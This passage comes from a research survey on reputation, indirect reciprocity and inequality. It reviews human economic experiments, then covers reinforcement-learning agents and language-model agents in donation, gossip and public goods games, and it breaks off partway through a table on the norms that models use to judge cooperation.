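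In the second experiment, recipients rated the givers from one to five stars instead of repaying them, supposedly to help later investors decide whom to trust. Among givers who never shared half, the rich averaged 0.8 stars more than the poor. Investors then chose the highest-rated giver 93% of the time, so a small lead in stars could determine who received the money. These ratings are harder to interpret than the repayments, since recipients might have recommended rich givers because they thought investors would earn more from them.

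Hackel and Zaki explain the pattern with a reinforcement learning model, in which a person keeps a running value for each partner and adjusts it after every encounter according to the reward. If the reward is the number of points received, a rich partner gains value faster than an equally generous poor one. The participants whose choices depended most on points, and least on generosity, also helped the rich most. This last result is a correlation, whereas the effect of wealth comes from random assignment.

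### What people do when they learn others' incomes

Recipients in those experiments could see what each giver had. Outside the laboratory, people often see a gift without knowing the giver's income. In *Invisible Inequality Leads to Punishing the Poor and Rewarding the Rich*, Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran four experiments with participants recruited online, and in each they randomly assigned who would see incomes.

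In the simplest study, 315 people awarded a $1 bonus to one of five donors. The poorest donor earned under $25,000 a year and had given $1,874 to charity, at least 7.5% of income. The richest earned between $100,000 and $200,000 and had given $4,130, between 2% and 4% of income. Seeing the incomes made participants less likely to reward the richest donor and more likely to reward the poorest.

The next experiment was a ten-round public goods game for groups of five. In each round, the players received incomes of 55, 19, 13, 9 and 4 units, proportioned like the US income distribution. Their contributions were doubled and split equally among the group. Players then saw what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the group, they could pay one unit either to fine another player three units or to reward another player with three.

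The richest players contributed 37% of their income on average, about 20 units. The poorest contributed 71%, less than 3 units. Players who could not see incomes rewarded the rich more and fined the poor more, while players who could see them did the opposite.

A third experiment gave the highest incomes to the players who did best at a task, and let players fine and reward each other. The pattern was the same. In both games, groups that could see incomes contributed more in total and ended up more equal, as measured by the Gini index.

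| How players got their incomes | Gini index, incomes hidden | Gini index, incomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.238 | 0.169 |
| By doing well at a task | 0.255 | 0.124 |

Only the richest player in each group earned less when incomes were visible. In the second experiment, when incomes were hidden, the richest players cut their contributions over the ten rounds, while everyone else maintained theirs. A rich player could look generous while giving up little, so the fines and rewards put little pressure on the players who could have contributed most.

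Players who saw incomes fined the richest player more than anyone else, even when that player had contributed the same percentage as others. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some players simply wanted the rich to be slightly less well off.

Their fourth experiment supports the same conclusion. They showed 313 people how much parents in five New York school districts had donated to their schools, and asked which parents should pay an extra tax to help all five. When participants saw only the donations, 41.5% chose the poorest district and 4.4% the richest. When they also saw incomes, 7.1% chose the poorest and 77.3% the richest. Parents in the poorest district had donated less than parents in the richest, both in dollars and as a share of the district's median income (about 1% compared with about 2%), so the participants who saw incomes must have been thinking about who could afford the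 tax.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hackel and Zaki, whose participants favoured the rich although they could see what each giver had. The difference may be due to how people formed their opinions. Hackel and Zaki's recipients dealt with the same givers repeatedly and learned which ones were profitable. In the public goods games, players appeared under new random letters each round, so nobody could form a habit of liking a profitable partner. They had to compare five incomes and five contributions, which makes it easier to notice what share of their income each player contributed. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying only whether people learn from experience or from a list.

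### Visible wealth in networks

In *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), Nishi, Shirado and colleagues found that showing people each other's wealth can increase inequality in a game without fines or rewards.

In the experiment, 1,462 people played in 80 networks of about 17 players. Each player started with about five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or pay nothing, but could not give to only some neighbours. After each round, some players could drop a neighbour or link to someone new, knowing whether that person had given in that round.

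Nishi and colleagues randomly varied the inequality of starting wealth within networks. In some networks everyone started with 500 units, while in the most unequal ones 30% of players started with 1,150 and the rest with 200. In a randomly chosen half of the networks, players could also see their neighbours' current wealth.

When wealth was invisible, inequality settled at a Gini index of about 0.16, whatever its starting level. Cooperation explains much of the fall from higher starting levels. If a player with 1,150 units and one with 200 both earn 1,000, the gap stays at 950, but the richer player goes from having nearly six times as much as the poorer one to having 1.8 times as much.

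More of the initial inequality persisted when wealth was visible. In the most unequal networks, the final Gini index was about 0.10 higher than when wealth was invisible. In moderately unequal networks it was 0.04 higher, and in equal ones there was no clear difference. Visibility also lowered the cooperation rate by about 21 percentage points and left players with one fewer neighbour on average. Initial inequality by itself had no clear effect on cooperation.

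The inequality persisted mainly because of how rich players behaved. In very unequal networks with visible wealth, players who were richer than their neighbours cooperated less than those who were poorer, and rich players who had refused to cooperate tended to keep refusing while their poorer neighbours kept paying. Where everyone had started equal, players who became richer than their neighbours were more likely to cooperate than those who became poorer. Nishi and colleagues did not assign who would be richer in later rounds, so this part of the explanation is based on correlation, although their simulations showed that such behaviour was enough to reproduce the results.

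The experiment therefore shows that the rich can gain when others give without discriminating, but not that people prefer giving to the rich. In Hauser and colleagues' games, players could fine a rich person they saw contributing little. In the networks, they could only drop that neighbour when the chance arose, or stop helping all their neighbours at once. Making wealth visible seems to reduce inequality when people can respond to each person separately.

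Poorer players might still spend more than richer ones on imposing fines. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* cites earlier research in which poorer players were more likely to pay to punish partners who defected, while wealthy players defected in return, which saves money. In Hauser and colleagues' first public goods game, however, richer players spent slightly more on fines and rewards, if anything, and in the second there was no clear relation between wealth and spending.

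### Success handed out at random

If people give to those who have already received, a lucky start may become a lasting lead. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, a name Robert Merton gave it when he studied scientific careers. According to *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, small or accidental differences can grow this way until individual outcomes become hard to predict. Seller ratings in online markets can have a similar effect.

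In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) tested whether people give to those who already have more by handing out awards at random on Wikipedia. Records of successful people cannot settle this question, because those who succeed early may simply be better. The researchers took the most productive 1% of contributors and gave some of them barnstars, informal awards that editors use to thank each other. These editors became 60% more productive than the others and were six times more likely to receive further barnstars from the community.

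The editors were doing more work, so they may have deserved the further awards. But if awards rose in proportion to work, 60% more work would make them only about 1.6 times as likely. The rest of the increase could come from people noticing editors who already had an award, or from people rewarding the busiest editors disproportionately. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

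Online comments provide a cleaner test, because early success cannot make a comment better. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments on a website to receive an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote, or neither. Readers were more likely to vote up the comments that had started with an up-vote. Comments that had started with a down-vote drew more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out.

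Unearned success therefore lasted, while unearned failure did not. However, voting is free, and a reader who votes for a popular comment has just as many votes left for others. The barnstars also cost little, so neither experiment shows how much of their own money people would give to those who are already popular.

### Need and dislike of inequality

Some people don't repay a gift if repayment would make a rich person richer. *When Equality Trumps Reciprocity* reports a test with two versions of the trust game, in which the receiver can send money back to the sender. Sending money back reduces the inequality between the players in the standard version, but increases it in the sender's favour in the other. Players failed to reciprocate twice as often in the second version.

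That experiment concerns direct repayment, while Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay it forward*, studied dislike of inequality when people can respond to help by helping someone else. Three players hold chips worth $1 each, and a chip doubles when its owner gives it to the next player. The table lists the first, second and third players' chips before and after a gift.

| Who decides, and what happened before | Chips before | Chips after a gift | Share who gave |
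|---|---|---|---|
| Second player; the first had no choice | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 44.7% |
| Second player; the first gave | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 53.1% to 54.1% |
| Second player; the first refused to give | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 2 | 23.3% |
| First player | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 39.0% to 40.2% |

The first two rows have the same chips before and after, so neither wealth nor inequality can explain why people gave more often after receiving a gift. The drop in the third row is harder to interpret, because the second player was both poorer and treated worse. *Spreading inequality* (2018) suggests that bad treatment matters too, since people in that study passed on greed as well as generosity to someone uninvolved.

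The last row shows how dislike of inequality can discourage a gift. If the first player gives, the second has three chips to the first's two and may keep all three. First players gave less often than second players in the control game, even though their gift could go on to help a third person.

Chuan and Zhang then compared models of each participant's motives. A model with altruism, reciprocity and dislike of inequality was consistent with the choices of 90% of participants. Leaving out altruism reduced this to 30%, leaving out reciprocity to 70%, and leaving out dislike of inequality only to 88%. In this game, people who gave to the player with nothing seem to have done so mostly because they cared about that player or had received a gift themselves.

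Reciprocity can lead people to give to those who already have more. In the network experiment in *Good Samaritans in Networks*, most giving went from richer to poorer players, but 11.67% went from poorer to richer. Participants who had received more in the previous round made more of these upward gifts. They knew only how much they had received in total, so they could not have been repaying particular people. The earlier gifts were not assigned at random, so the pattern may have other explanations.

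### Generosity in public

Outside economic games, too, people give more when others can see them. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* describes a study by Bereczkei and colleagues in which the proportion of students who volunteered for charities rose from 25% to 50% when classmates could see who signed up. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, from 2025, cites a study in which public donations were 25% larger than private ones, but it also cites a review of many studies, which found that being watched had only a small positive effect.

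Being watched does not motivate everyone. *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting* notes that some donors choose to conceal their donations.

Evidence that others repay visible generosity is more limited. In an experiment by Sylwester and Roberts, also described in *Reputational concerns, not altruism*, people who were generous in a first round attracted more generous partners in a second and earned more overall. Players chose how generous to be, so other differences between them may partly explain the higher earnings.

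A public list of donations also shows what people gave but not what they had. Under those conditions, participants in Hauser and colleagues' study rewarded the rich and fined the poor, so publicity could raise total donations while giving most of the credit to the people with the most money.

### Reputation in four Colombian communities

People in a village usually know roughly what their neighbours own. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural communities in Colombia, most of whom lived in poverty. Each person saw photographs of the community's adults and played three games for real money:

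- **Giving:** players could keep a small stock of coins or place them on other people's photographs.
- **Taking:** a coin lay on each photograph, and players could take it for themselves.
- **Punishing:** players could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone's earnings by 4,000.

The people in the photographs never learned who had done what. Players also marked which of their neighbours were especially generous or selfish in everyday life. The table shows how these reputations were related to how the community treated a person, beyond what individual relationships could explain. A value of 1 would be a perfect match, and "unclear" means that the data were compatible with there being no relation.

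| | Coastal | Lowland | Highland | Altiplano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reputation and receiving gifts | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Generous reputation and having coins taken | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Selfish reputation and being punished | 0.73 | 0.84 | Unclear | 0.57 |
| Selfish reputation and having coins taken | Unclear | Unclear | 0.36 | Unclear |

People with generous reputations received more and lost less in all four places. Because the choices were secret, players could not have been giving to improve their own reputations. Players stole 41% to 59% of the coins they could have taken, but punished only 1% to 3% of the people they could have punished.

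Need also mattered. Players who talked through their choices said they took from wealthy people, especially stingy ones, and avoided taking from those most in need. Many poor people who could not afford to be generous still received gifts. People with selfish reputations even had a slight tendency to receive more. Redhead and colleagues believe this is because neighbours see the poorest as selfish but help them anyway.

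If they are right, these communities partly confuse wealth with generosity when they judge people, much as Hackel and Zaki's raters did. Giving by need then partly offsets the unfairness. The study cannot confirm this because the analysis did not include each person's wealth. The study is also purely correlational, so a generous person may receive gifts because of a good reputation, or because of friendships that produce both the gifts and the praise.

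Neighbours also disagreed too much about some people for a single reputation to describe them. In the coastal and altiplano communities, people whom many neighbours called generous were often called selfish by many others. A wealthy person who gives to only some neighbours could earn both descriptions.

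## Reinforcement-learning agents that see reputations

Unlike the people in the Colombian communities, reinforcement-learning agents start with no knowledge of what it means to be called generous. At first, an agent acts more or less at random. It receives a reward after each move and keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth in each situation. It mostly picks the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries others. The agent changes its behaviour as it plays, whereas the evolved CAB programs' settings changed only between generations.

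Agents that learn independently usually end up refusing to help. Suppose each player in a pair can give up 1 so that the other gains 5, and all agents start by choosing at random. Half of all partners help, so an agent earns 2.5 on average when it refuses and 1.5 when it helps. The agents therefore learn to refuse, until everyone earns 0. Each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its environment, so it does not account for their learning.

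Researchers can try to prevent this by rewarding agents directly for having a good reputation, or by designing the game so that agents learn from playing it that a good reputation leads to higher rewards.

### Clean Up with people and agents

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, built the concern for reputation into the agents. The agents played Clean Up, a public goods game in the form of a simple video game. Five players earn points by picking apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, and the more there is, the more slowly the apples grow. Players can clean the river, but they can't pick apples while they are at the river. They can also give up 4 points to fine another player 40.

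In London, 120 people in groups of five played seven two-minute rounds in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. People cleaned more when they were identifiable, and their groups collected more apples.

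McKee and colleagues then trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides the points for apples, each agent received a penalty:

**penalty = α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) + β × (excess above it)**

α ranges from 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20, so an agent's penalty for cleaning less than average is about 15 times its penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount.

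If nobody cleans, nobody is below average and there is no penalty. But if one agent cleans by chance and contributes 1 unit, the group's average rises to 0.2. The cleaner is 0.8 above the average and loses about 0.14, while each of the other four is 0.2 below it and loses about 0.54. Those four can reduce their penalty by cleaning too. In the anonymous condition, the program added heavy noise to agents' observations of each other's cleaning, which weakened this pressure to clean.

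Identifiability changed the agents' behavior in the same direction as people's on every measure. When identifiable, both cleaned more, collected more apples, took turns at the river more, and kept less to separate stretches of it. The published test statistics allow a rough comparison of effect sizes. The table shows how much of the variation between rounds identifiability accounts for, after setting aside differences between groups.

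| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 39% | 78% |
| Apples collected by the group | 22% | 87% |
| Taking turns | 9% | 71% |
| Keeping to separate stretches | 31% | 58% |

The model therefore predicts the direction of the human response but greatly overestimates its consistency, especially for turn-taking. Some of the gap may come from practice, since each agent trained for 100 million steps in a single condition, while people had about 15 minutes in each condition.

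Nine of the ten researchers later published a more cautious reading of the same data in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They do not claim that people cooperated because of reputation, and they accept that other models might fit as well. However, they point out that most earlier ways of making agents cooperate in Clean Up depend on how rewards are distributed or how the group behaves, rather than on who did what. Anonymity should make no difference to such agents.

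They also suggest why both people and agents took turns. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, so players can easily learn that someone else should go. Players would discover the benefits of dividing up the river only if all five happened to stay in separate areas long enough to notice the result.

The identifiable condition gave people a way to recognize each other, a record of everyone's cleaning, and a clear target for fines, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three. The agents' penalty also differs from indirect reciprocity, because it applies to a poor record even if no other agent responds to that record. Clean Up therefore shows how agents behave when a poor reputation is penalized, but not whether agents rewarded only for apples would learn to seek a good one.

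### Learning that a good reputation pays

The first results on agents without a built-in concern for reputation were discouraging. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had ten agents play the two-sided game described above in random pairs. A central judge assigned reputations by Stern Judging, one of the leading eight norms, and erred once in a thousand verdicts. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation at b/c = 5, but the learning agents cooperated hardly more than when the judge labelled everyone bad. Even at b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

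Even under a good norm, a good reputation is worthless if nobody discriminates. Suppose that a share x of the other players are discriminators. An agent that refuses a good partner saves c but loses a gift worth b in the next round with probability x, so helping pays only if

**x > c/b.**

This is Nowak's condition, with the share of discriminators replacing the probability of knowing a reputation. With b = 5 and c = 1, a learner gains by discriminating only if at least a fifth of the others do.

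Later work suggests that learners can get past this point without help. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results from populations of 500 agents. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, the agents learned to discriminate and cooperation took hold. Cooperation collapsed under image scoring and under Shunning, a norm that gives a good reputation only for helping a good player. Under both successful norms, discriminators and defectors competed at first, and cooperation rose quickly once there were enough discriminators, with fewer needed under Stern Judging.

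Chiva Gil's agents see both their own reputation and their partner's, whereas agents in the 2021 study learned a value for each move based only on whether the partner was good or bad. The learning method, Q-learning, adds to each reward an estimate of the next situation's value. An agent that sees its own reputation can therefore learn that a good one is valuable and credit the gift that earned it. If it sees only the next partner's reputation, which its last move did not affect, the estimate gives it no reason to prefer helping.

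Chiva Gil attributes the better results to both the learning method and what agents see. Cooperation was more likely when updates were partly random, or when the speed of learning depended on how often an agent had tried a move. These findings contradict the conclusion that Q-learners can't use reputations, but they come from a simple game in which a central system sees and judges every act. Chiva Gil plans to replace that system with gossip, and to test reputations in games such as Clean Up, where an observer would have to judge a series of moves.

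### A minority of programmed agents

Designers can supply some of the discriminators that learners need around them. Anastassacos and colleagues fixed a few agents as discriminators, which helped only partners with a good reputation, and let the rest learn. With b/c = 5 and Stern Judging, cooperation became reliable when two of the ten agents were fixed. Each learner then met a fixed discriminator in two out of nine encounters, or 22%, just above the 20% threshold. With only one fixed agent, it would have been 11%. The share of fixed agents needed was about the same in populations of other sizes.

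The learners also learned to discriminate, rather than exploit the fixed agents or help everyone, because under Stern Judging a player loses its good reputation by helping someone with a bad one. Fixed discriminators could not produce cooperation when the judge gave everyone a bad reputation regardless of what they did.

Fixed agents also establish what the labels mean, because a learner sees only a 1 or a 0 and isn't told that 1 means good. If some agents help only players labelled 1 and others help only players labelled 0, then under Stern Judging everyone in the first group ends up with a 1 and everyone in the second with a 0. Each group helps its own members and refuses to help the other.

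Anastassacos and colleagues found such splits when they tried another remedy, which they call introspection. Part of an agent's reward was what it would have earned against a copy of itself. This discouraged plain defection, but because agents sometimes disagreed about the labels, cooperation never exceeded 75%. Making 5% of the population fixed discriminators raised cooperation to at least 90%.

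In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) asked whether programmed agents could have the same effect on people. Their "people" are simulated players who tend to copy higher-earning strategies, so this is an evolutionary model, not an experiment. Everyone plays the donation game with public reputations, but the programmed agents never change their strategy.

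The effect depended on that strategy:

- A small share of discriminators increased cooperation throughout the population, even when b/c was so low that players would otherwise have defected.
- Agents that helped everyone could not sustain cooperation, because defectors exploited them.
- Agents that never helped undermined cooperation among the others.

Programmed discriminators were even more beneficial when everyone considered them good whatever they did, probably because they gave other players a steady supply of good recipients. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, a player can improve a bad reputation by helping a good player but not by helping a bad one, so good recipients matter most when there are few of them.

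This advantage depends on the agents deserving the trust, because people who assume that a programmed agent is good would also help one that never gives. Real people might not copy successful strategies as the simulated ones do, and might judge a machine's refusal to give differently from a person's.

### Cooperation that leaves out a minority

A population can cooperate at a high rate while one group receives very little. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided players into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. Both a player's decision and the norm could depend on whether the recipient belonged to the player's own group. For example, a norm might use Stern Judging within groups and image scoring between them. Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's.

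They first checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group, with b/c = 5 and 1% errors. The table shows every kind of stable combination.

| Majority's strategy | Minority's strategy | Stable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Never helps | Never helps | 256 of 256 |
| Ignores group membership | Ignores group membership | 18 of 2,304 |
| Treats the groups differently | Never helps | 68 of 3,072 |
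| Treats the groups differently | Treats the groups differently | 10 of 36,864 |

If the majority never helps, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas a majority can cooperate internally and ignore a minority that never helps. A minority player gains little from a good reputation if the majority won't help it anyway, so its refusals are hard to interpret, though they may look like free riding.

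Some norms that treat the two groups differently still supported high and equal cooperation, because players themselves ignored group membership. In the fairest and most cooperative cases, the norm used Stern Judging or Simple Standing within groups and either one between groups.

Smit and Santos also found that the norm for judging members of the other group could be much cruder, even image scoring, without greatly reducing cooperation. In a population of 45 majority and 5 minority players, a majority player meets the other group in about 10% of encounters, while a minority player does so in about 92%. The between-group norm therefore applies to most of a minority player's encounters, and average cooperation can hide its effect on them.

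Fifty learning agents then replaced the stability test. The program credited whatever an agent received to its most recent decision as a donor, to help the agent connect a gift with the behavior that had earned it. Even with b/c = 10, agents failed to reach the fair and cooperative outcome under some norms that support it in theory. Under Stern Judging and its close variants, they fell only slightly short of that outcome. At lower b/c ratios, the result depended heavily on how many agents started out as discriminators.

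### Learning how to judge

In all these studies, someone chose the norm in advance. Anastassacos and colleagues also removed the central judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent labelled the two players, and agents had to learn which labels to give. Agents earned nothing directly from judging, and could benefit from accurate labels only if other agents also judged well and used the labels.

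Without help, the reinforcement-learning agents learned to defect. Once everyone defects, the agents can learn nothing from reputation labels. Even when half the population were fixed discriminators, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised this to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the agents settled on image scoring.

Anastassacos and colleagues describe image scoring with discriminators as a stable outcome. According to the theory for pairs, it should be unstable, because even justified refusals lower a discriminator's reputation. But half of the population in these simulations were fixed discriminators, which may have kept free riders out.

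In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that agents could learn to judge one another without any fixed discriminators. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. Every agent had one neural network for deciding whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the ratings it received.

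The first network learned from a reward that depended partly on reputation:

**reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation]**

Here β is the share of the payoff that does not depend on reputation. Suppose β is one half, all of an agent's neighbours cooperate, and a defector earns 1.3 from each cooperator while two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector with a reputation of 0.05 then receives a reward of about 0.68 per neighbour. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 receives about 0.88, so cooperation is now the better choice.

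The second network learned to give ratings that would lead neighbours to act in ways that raised the rater's payoff. It was also penalised for disagreeing with others who rated the same agent. Defectors ended up with reputations below 0.1.

Ren and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones. The table gives cooperation rates in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| What agents had | Defector gains 1.1, victim loses 0.1 | Defector gains 1.3, victim loses 0.3 |
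|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past moves only | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations as information | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations that also changed rewards | 100% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough to make agents cooperate in the milder game, but in the harsher one they cooperated only when a bad reputation directly reduced their reward. A designer can add this penalty during training, but an agent's owner would have little reason to accept it if the agent could earn more by ignoring its reputation.

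Cooperation also depended on where agents were. It fell at first, while the agents were still learning to rate each other, but survived in clusters of cooperators that later expanded. These clusters matter because reputation multiplies losses as well as gains in the reward formula, so a cooperator surrounded by defectors does worse with a good reputation than with a bad one.

Agents cooperated most when the penalty for disagreement had a weight of 0.2. They cooperated less without the penalty, and weighting it as heavily as payoffs produced the worst result in the hardest game that Ren and colleagues compared. Two raters can agree by making the same mistake, so too much pressure to agree can stop them from learning who cooperates. The method also partly avoids the problem of private opinions, because neighbours respond to an average rating that they can all see.

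Rating a neighbour doesn't reduce an agent's own reward in this model, even though it changes the reward the neighbour gets from its actions. In gifting, which Lupu and Precup studied in 2020, an agent can use a move to pass some of its own reward to another agent, which may learn to repeat whatever it did just before. The giver doesn't need a reputation signal, but it must be able to see the behaviour it wants to encourage. However, third parties can't learn from the gift whether the recipient deserves their help. Because giving reduces the agent's own reward, it also has an incentive to leave the task to others, as does a player who must give up reward to punish someone.

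## Language-model agents in giving and public goods games

Reinforcement-learning agents have to discover by trial and error that a good reputation is worth having. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, start with more information because their training text includes a great deal about generosity, gossip and free riding. Researchers have a language model play a game by giving it a prompt that describes the rules and what has happened so far, then treating its reply as its move. The model does not change during the game, but the history in its prompt grows.

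### A donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether agents could develop cooperative norms by passing on successful strategies. The results, from December 2024, are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced.

Each society had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give away any share of what they held, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, and they did not know how long the game would last. A donor saw what share the recipient had given last time, what share the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. This is roughly what a donor needs to know to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

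Before playing, every agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The six richest agents went on to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those of GPT-4o became slightly poorer. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to open by giving 20% of its units, while one in the tenth planned to give 6%. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with 40%, and one in the tenth with 62%.

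Final wealth exaggerates such differences because gifts compound. Agents who always gave everything would finish with 30,720 units on average, compared with about 390 for agents who always gave half.

Cooperation among Claude agents grew in three of five runs, where the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average. It failed in the other two, where the first generation gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum of early generosity, much as, in the theory for pairs, discriminators need a minimum share of the population. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold.

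In a second version of the game, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude societies became richer with this option, GPT-4o societies changed little, and Gemini societies became much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude.

The Claude figure amounts to at most about four punishments across all five runs, so the fines themselves can hardly have caused the improvement. The threat of a fine may have helped, as it does in Murase's model. But the Claude runs varied so much that the improvement could also be chance.

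### What gossip adds

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record of past gifts. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues made agents rely on gossip instead. Their agents played the donation game in random pairs, switched roles after every round and never met the same partner twice. Only the two players saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

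Each agent's model wrote the gossip in response to one prompt and decided whether to give in response to another, based on the public messages and the agent's own experience. The prompts included an instruction to pursue the agent's own long-term payoff. After each round, the agent wrote notes on how it could do better.

Zhu and colleagues worked out when a selfish player should give in this game. Suppose Ada is a donor now and will be a recipient next round. A gift costs her c now and can bring her b next round if the next donor has heard about it. If she values next round's payoff at γ times the same payoff now, giving is worthwhile when

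**γ ≥ c/b.**

This has the same form as Nowak's condition, with Ada's patience replacing the probability that others know her reputation. If nobody gossips, the next donor can't know what she did, so she should refuse. She should also refuse if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody will be rewarded for giving in the round before it, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

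Even in an endless game with gossip, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to give, so the models' behavior cannot be predicted from the theory alone. The table shows how often donors gave when the game had no foreseeable end, although in practice each agent took only four turns as donor. It follows Zhu and colleagues in separating reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, from chat models, which reply directly.

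| Model | Category | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

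Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, and all eight gave most of the time with it. The results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are uncertain because each model's five runs differed widely.

With gossip, the two categories cooperated about equally, at 87% and 85% on average. They differed when, according to the theory, they had no reason to help. When the prompt announced a last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Reasoning models also gave less when told to care less about the future. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, rather than being less cooperative by nature.

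In their gossip, most models praised donors who gave. When a donor refused, reasoning models usually criticized the refusal, while chat models mostly reported it neutrally.

Relying on recipients for news has a weakness, since a donor who refuses a free rider depends on that free rider to report the refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested a harsher version of this problem by adding two agents that never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped giving to agents who kept refusing.

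Agents cooperated less when they could post only a 1 or a 0 instead of a full message. Cooperation fell sharply if nobody told them which number meant good, a problem that Anastassacos and colleagues' learners also had. Several models cooperated less even when the numbers had an agreed meaning.

However, all the agents read the same messages, so they avoided much of the disagreement that undermines cooperation when observers see different events. Gossip passed from one agent to another could work less well.

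### Responding to a score and to being watched

Donors can respond to others' reputations without caring about their own. In May 2026, Jung, Oh and colleagues (*SODE*) tested for both responses in five small open models. Two were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) and three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think). The models played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers with image scores from −5 to 5. In half of the rounds, the researchers told the model in the prompt that future opponents would see its choice.

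| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high scorers compared with low scorers | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation when the partner had no score | 60% | 20% |

Both kinds of model favoured partners with good scores, but making the models' own choices public had a much smaller effect. Being watched had a larger effect on people in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, who could earn real money from a good record. The models' games, by contrast, ended after one round, so the promised future opponents never appeared.

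### Whom models call good

If agents are to judge one another, the norm they apply also matters. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (July 2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues presented 43,200 short stories to 21 models. In each story, one person helped or refused to help another, whom the model had been told to regard as good or bad, and the model rated the first person.

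When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B usually approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, most models approved of helping but differed on whether refusing was acceptable. Their judgements lay between image scoring and Simple Standing. Within a model family, newer and larger versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

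Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who judged each other by these norms and copied successful strategies. The table gives average cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions, with b/c = 5 and an error rate of 1%.

| Norm | Cooperation | Models close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple Standing | 75% | Newer versions in several families, in part |
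| Image scoring | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | 24% | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part |

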